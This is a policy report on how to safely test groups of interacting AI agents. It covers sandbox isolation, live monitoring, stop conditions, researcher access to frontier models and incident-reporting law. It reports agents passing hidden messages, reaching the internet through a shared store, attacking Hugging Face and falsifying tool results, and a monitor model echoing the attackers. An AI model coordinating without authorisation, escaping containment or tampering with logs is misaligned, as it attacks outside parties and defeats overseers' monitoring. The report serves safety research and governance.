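Isolation limits what agents can reach. The market team's experiment needs little outside access because its sellers only post prices and exchange messages. Its sandbox could block every connection except those to the models' developers, and with open-weight models it could block those too. The experiment would lose almost no realism, but the same isolation would defeat much of the purpose of testing agents that shop on real websites.

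The team would also have to isolate the markets from each other. The 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs that might communicate, too many to check one at a time, and a single shared service can connect them all. It's easier to list the shared services and give each market its own copy. The copies take up storage and gradually go out of date, but these drawbacks are minor for a simulated drinks market.

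When a test needs an outside world, researchers can build a synthetic network of websites, companies and people that exist only in the test. If OpenAI's agents had broken into an imitation of Hugging Face, researchers could have watched the whole attack without a victim. However, agents may notice the imitation, as some did in the Network's third exercise. Suspecting that they are being watched may make some agents behave worse and others better, so researchers can't simply correct for the effect. Stored copies of real web pages look more convincing, but an agent that emails the people behind them will get no reply.

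Live supervision reduces realism less, as long as the agents don't know about it. Its main drawback is the work involved. The market experiment has 2.4 million turns, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would raise 240 false alarms. Staff would need 120 hours to check them at half an hour each. Reading the transcripts afterwards is expensive too. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, more than the $300,000 maximum of the smaller award in the joint research call.

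A monitor also has to compare agents, because if one agent posts a password and another uses it an hour later, neither transcript shows the whole break-in. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, since copies of one model may fail in the same way. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the attacking agents' view of events.

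Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases they noticed were small trials. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The market team could rely less on transcripts by recording every price and message on a machine that the agents cannot reach.

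Stop conditions are rules, set in advance, for ending a run. The team might stop any market in which an agent tries to contact an outside address or another market. A fixed rule would have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's duty staff had to judge for themselves whether to stop the test. But stopping a run prevents the team from seeing how it would have ended, and the runs that trigger a stop are often the most interesting. The team should count these runs as a separate outcome. If it discarded six stopped markets out of 60 and reported only the other 54, it would leave out the behaviour it was looking for.

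Clear instructions take less work than any of these controls, although an agent may ignore them. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people online. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that its models attack outside systems over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. But instructions can also remove the behaviour under study, so the market team should tell its sellers never to act outside the market, but should not tell them to avoid fixing prices.

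### What changed afterwards

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal research model, and it removed the shared store from the environment where the tests had run. In August, it said that high-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and that high-risk tests may reach web content only through a restricted service. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its frontier models.

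OpenAI aims to notify staff of serious alarms within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In August the company was still developing tools to halt tests across its research systems, an automatic shutdown for when nobody responds, and a list of behaviours that require escalation, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents.

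OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company now knows what to look for. It had also received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so the rule about pausing may matter more than better detection. The agents in July sent nearly 600 messages an hour on average. Even with an hour's delay, there would have been time to stop an attack that took days to prepare, but not one that took minutes.

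UK AISI announced three changes. Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Monitors will watch tests as they run and be able to block actions. Designers will assume that an agent may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a solution. The institute also planned an independent review by METR and began auditing its past tests. According to Noqta, OpenAI said it would revisit isolation and stop conditions in high-risk tests by outside organisations.

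### Should dangerous tests move to a few secure facilities?

These changes protect the two organisations' own tests but give other researchers nowhere safe to run theirs. Governments could set up a few secure facilities for dangerous experiments on groups of agents, with separate networks, staff on duty at all hours and regularly tested shutdown systems. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five full-time people, which few university groups could afford. If OpenAI and UK AISI both failed to contain their agents, a small laboratory would probably do no better with the same models and settings.

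Moving the same experiments to fewer sites would make a serious accident much less likely only if those sites also ran each experiment more safely. If 40 laboratories each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 33%. With four such laboratories it would be about 4%, but if those four ran all the experiments of the original 40, each would run ten times as many, and most of the reduction would disappear. The July incidents took place at well-funded organisations with security teams, so money and expertise do not guarantee safer experiments.

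Concentrating the research would also shut out most of the people who could find mistakes. Anderson argues that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do, and a licence requirement for every group experiment would slow the work that could provide such measurements. It would also leave the research to the governments and developers whose own tests had gone wrong. Much of the research is harmless. For example, agents in a naming game or a simulated fishery have no means of affecting anyone outside it.

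Restrictions should therefore depend on what the agents can do, not on how many there are or on the topic of the test. OpenAI's message board began when an agent needed a missing protein database file, and two weeks later agents were using the store to reach the internet. A rule that covered only hacking tests would have missed the board's beginnings. Better criteria would be whether agents can run code or reach shared services or the internet, whether the developer's safeguards are off, and how capable the model is.

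By these criteria, the market team could work at its own university, since its sellers cannot run code or contact anyone outside the market. The experiment on peer influence would need a secure facility, because it uses capable agents with hacking tools and no filters. Researchers elsewhere could still design it. They would test their code on a harmless version of the experiment, then send the code to the facility, where staff would run it and return the results after a security check.

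Researchers who use a shared test facility would lose the freedom to change an experiment halfway through, and they might wait months for a place. The facility's host could also turn down a study because its results might be embarrassing. To prevent that, a panel independent of both the host and the developers should choose the experiments, while the facility's staff keep the power to stop any run that becomes dangerous.

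## Who gets access to frontier models and to records of what agents do?

Researchers at a secure facility would still need models to test. Developers decide who may use their most capable models, and in 2026 the US government began to influence those decisions. Outsiders have even less access to records of what agents do after companies put them to work.

### Four levels of access

The market team's plan relies on the lowest level of access, the public service that any customer can buy. At the second level, the developer reduces the safeguards, for instance by switching off filters that block requests for help with crime. The third level covers early versions of a model, including copies saved during training. The highest level covers a model's internals and the company's records about it.

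| Access | What researchers can do | A question the market team could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send prompts and connect the model to tools | Do agents on sale today form cartels? |
| Reduced safeguards | Give instructions that filters would normally block | Can these agents keep a cartel going when told to? |
| Early versions | Compare the model at different stages of training | Did training make collusion more likely? |
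| Internals | Read raw reasoning, internal values, training data or company logs | Did a seller plan the price rise before it wrote to anyone? |

The second level matters even to a team that doesn't study hacking, because a filter could stop the market team from checking that its sellers can run a cartel when told to.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But many outside tests have used the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument.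 OpenAI suspects that training rewarded its agents for leaving each other messages, and outsiders could check that only with copies of the model from before and after that training.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR, an outside group, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR therefore has experience keeping competing companies' information confidential, which a joint market test would also require.

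### Do developers allow rival models to meet?

Developers seem to tolerate experiments that mix their models. Andon Labs has put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and a Chinese developer in one vending-machine market and published the results. But the companies' standard terms restrict using a model's output to train a competing model. Training a cheap substitute to copy Claude's decisions as a seller might break that rule even if nobody sold the substitute, so the market team should ask for written permission first.

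Rules against illegal use are another obstacle. An automated filter may flag a researcher who instructs sellers to fix prices as a customer breaking the law, and the developer may suspend the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. Every company whose models are in the market would have to make this promise, since one suspension would end the experiment.

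Researcher access programmes have a similar limitation, because each company gives credits only for its own models. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 per project, enough for three runs of the cheaper market on GPT-6 Sol. A team that wants to mix models from different companies has to apply to each one separately, and the grants may not overlap.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful test scenario. This is even more true for groups of agents, because agents can be combined in so many ways. But the companies tested how individual models behaved and did not test how a Claude agent and a GPT agent would treat each other in a market.

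Testing two unreleased models together is harder still, because both have to be available at the same time. Suppose two developers each release four models a year and give testers three weeks with each one before release. Each developer then has a model in testing for 12 weeks of the year. If their schedules are unrelated, the testing periods overlap for (12/52)² of the year, or slightly under three weeks. A short interruption at either company could use up most of that time.

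### The dispute over British access

British testers had good access until September 2026, when it was interrupted. In June of that year, a government minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to other leading models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

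On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The report relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, as Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* explains. The accounts that followed differ a lot in how well they are established:

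| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| UK AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 in September | UK AISI confirmed it |
| The White House asked for new models to be withheld | Politico's unnamed sources; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's inference; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph reported it on 11 October; the White House and both companies gave no immediate comment |
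| UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced it on 12 October |
| UK AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards | UK AISI published the results on 1 December |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. The Indian Express notes in its report of Narayan's announcement that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The announcement was also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the only model he named was Google's, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

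UK AISI's December results are stronger evidence that it had access to OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network with no human defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The results do not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

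### The American case and the British one

The US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The request was in line with earlier restrictions. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). An export control order had already led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). In August, sources told CNBC that the government also had to approve the companies' lists of early partners, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web,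 *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

The security concern is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown weaknesses in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. In October, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Each extra organisation that holds such a model also increases the risk that it will leak or misbehave. In July, for example, UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during tests with the filters switched off.

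Britain argues that the same weaknesses threaten every country, so more competent testers make everyone safer. "These risks do not stop at national borders", the government said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. UK AISI also has more money than its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Britain announced another £120 million for its institute in October, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

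Suppose American and British testers use different methods, and each team independently has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. At least one team would then find it 84% of the time. The US could test first and still keep most of that benefit by limiting its own review to perhaps two weeks. An open-ended review is harder to defend because the model could be released publicly before British testers had seen it.

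University researchers are more exposed to such restrictions than UK AISI. Bloomberg reported that the US government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Under a similar order, a university team with even one foreign member might have to stop partway through an experiment, and it would have no minister to negotiate on its behalf.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

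On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working at a developer's offices and using its internal systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and described the evaluators' access as "employee-like".

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, but those secrets may also be evidence about a model's risks.

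Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or some details of how the models are built. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company. METR can publish without permission, though Anthropic can remove information in a few agreed categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

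OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement covering four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to weaken the company's controls. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models among the resources OpenAI may share, depending on the assessment.

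This is much more than outsiders usually get, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme still falls short of the September pledge, which seems the fairest reading.

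Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Research on interacting agents is limited mainly because each evaluator works inside one company. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent an evaluator from reading both sides of a negotiation between a Claude agent and a GPT agent. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to compare the two sides if each company agreed. None of the four OpenAI projects is mainly about groups of agents,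 though an assessment of monitoring could include them.

### When access does not produce evidence

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let the investigators from METR and Redwood Research read transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could work out from these how the attack spread, but not how much the agents had influenced each other. They could not run an experiment to settle this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

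Analysing more transcripts would not have answered that question and would have been expensive. The investigators used roughly $300 in credits per transcript, so even 20,000 would have cost about $6 million.

The market team could run into the same problem even with perfect access. Suppose evaluators inside a company study 40 markets with unusually high prices and find private messages about pricing in 30 of them. If sellers also send such messages in three quarters of the markets with normal prices, the messages don't explain the difference in prices. The evaluators need to study both kinds of market and, ideally, to turn private messaging on and off at random.

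Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thought that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Embedded evaluators could therefore gain more from permission to run a few experiments of their own than from access to more documents.

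### What a useful record contains

Researchers who want to study agents at work, and not only in tests, need records from real businesses. Suppose two sales agents both raise the price of a drink from $2.00 to $2.30 within a minute. Each part of a good dataset helps to rule out an innocent explanation:

| Part of the record | Innocent explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Linked transcripts of what each agent wrote and read | Neither seller saw the other's message or price |
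| Identities of the agents and their owners | One company owns both shops |
| Order and time of events | The second seller had already made its decision |
| State of the market, such as costs and stock | The wholesale price went up for everyone |
| Model and version | Two copies of one model reacted in the same way to the same news |

Most public datasets, including Destefanis and Aste's, come from teams of agents with a shared task. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues released MAST-Data, a collection of more than 1,600 records from seven systems for building agent teams, with the types of failure labelled. People can also watch the AI Village and read posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but they can't see the private instructions and reasoning behind the Moltbook posts. ARIA's planned release of transcripts from its Arena could add records of agents with competing owners.

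Even good records can be hard to interpret. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, and anyone can use the labelled logs to test them.

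Privacy is one reason companies release so little. A shopping agent's transcripts may contain addresses, passwords and details of health problems. Removing names does not fix this, because the links between records that make a dataset useful also make people recognisable. Suppose someone knows four things a neighbour bought, each of which was bought by one person in 50. If the purchases are unrelated, only about one person in 6.25 million bought all four, so the neighbour's record would probably stand out in any city.

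Commercial secrecy makes records of agents' exchanges harder to publish when several companies are involved, because each must agree. A seller's instructions to its agent may include the lowest price it would accept, and developers often hide a model's raw reasoning so that rivals can't copy it. If five companies each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 17% of the time. Leaving out the companies that refused could bias a dataset, because they might be the ones with something to hide.

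A secure data room would avoid some of these problems. Several countries already let approved researchers analyse confidential tax or health records this way, with staff checking the results before releasing them. The market team could send in a program that searched for suspicious price rises and get back only counts. The host would have to refuse queries narrow enough to identify one customer or reveal one company's pricing.

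### What companies must report

Governments can also collect records of failures by requiring companies to report them. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

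California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The main categories involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

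None of these state or EU rules requires a single agent to have caused the harm. The EU's definition includes incidents that an AI system led to indirectly, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cases where a model materially contributes to the damage. So a failure involving several agents that killed people could count under either law.

A cartel would probably fall outside all of them. Suppose 50 sales agents overcharge ten million customers by $4 each. The total loss is $40 million, but nobody is hurt, no property is damaged and no infrastructure fails. California's threshold for catastrophic financial damage is more than $1 billion from a single incident, and it covers only certain kinds of conduct, such as cyberattacks and theft. Competition authorities could still prosecute the sellers, but they would have to detect the cartel first.

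A harm that meets a reporting threshold may still go unreported if no single developer sees enough of it. If a Claude agent sends a false invoice and a GPT agent pays it, Anthropic sees an odd document and OpenAI sees an ordinary payment. Regulators could ask platforms to give each transaction between agents a common reference number, so that incomplete reports from different developers could be matched.

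Researchers may not learn much from the reports that do arrive. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Its attorney general has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. Researchers could learn more from the details of those 80 incidents, including the minor incidents, than from a yearly total.

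### The September 2026 memo

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* addresses several of these gaps. The memo came out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution at a conference in Paris. It recommends action in five areas:

- Identify: standard IDs for agents, and registries of models, so that investigators can find out who is responsible for an action.
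- Evaluate: sandboxes and tests for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that acts as fast as the agents do.
- Report: ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and purchasing rules that reward responsible behaviour.

Permanent IDs for agents would help investigators, but public ones would also let competitors follow a company's agent from deal to deal and work out its strategy. A registry could give each agent a different pseudonym on every platform and link these pseudonyms only for an investigator with legal authority.

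Financial markets, one of the fields from which the memo draws lessons, already use automatic containment. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. A marketplace could pause its sales agents when prices rise 10% in an hour without a rise in costs. This would catch a cartel that raised prices suddenly but miss one that raised them by 1% a week for ten weeks. People studying the records would have to find the slower cartel.

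Early reporting is the memo's most useful addition to existing laws, which mostly apply only after serious harm. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report unauthorised communication between agents would have covered those messages. Such a duty would also produce many trivial reports, so regulators might require a short notice in most cases and a full account only when agents had tried to get around a control.

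### Legal rights, middle powers and a joint laboratory

Britain could pass a law giving UK AISI the right to test models, as the EU has already done for its AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Office can evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, demand access to them through the developer's service or source code, and appoint outside experts. The Act does not mention tests that run two companies' models together, but the Office could try to obtain both models and run such a test itself.

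A legal right of access would be most useful for models that a company wants to sell in the country concerned. It would not help much with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If Britain demanded a model and Washington forbade its export, Anthropic would probably obey Washington. A strict British law could also lead developers to release models later in Britain than elsewhere.

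Several countries together would have more influence. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign an AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing a Politico analysis, reports that he would need support from both the United States and China.

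Middle powers could pool staff, GPUs and records without anyone's permission, which would be enough for large experiments on open-weight models. Pooled money would not buy them access to unreleased American models, but joint purchasing might help them get it. If governments that together spend billions on AI bought only from developers that allowed joint tests, developers that refused would lose sales. The countries would have to keep to this rule even when a developer that refused released an attractive new model.

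The most ambitious remedy is a joint international laboratory. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof of what countries can achieve with shared scientific infrastructure. She also wants to link the Network of institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI. The comparison works well for cost and openness but less well for access, because CERN's members own their accelerator, whereas an AI laboratory would have to train its own frontier models, at enormous cost, or borrow them from companies.

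The laboratory might be able to run multi-agent tests without holding the models. Each developer could keep its model on its own servers and connect it to a neutral market run by the laboratory. The laboratory would assign the agents to conditions at random, record every price and message, and publish results under rules agreed in advance. No developer would have to give its parameters to a rival or a foreign government.

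This arrangement also has weaknesses. Developers would know that a test was under way and could adjust their models for it. They would also see the messages that rivals' agents sent to theirs, though this happens in any real sale. To make special treatment harder, the laboratory could mix the test with ordinary customer traffic, or compare the results with results from the same models bought anonymously after release. The laboratory would still need American cooperation, because a US order could keep unreleased models from connecting to a foreign market.
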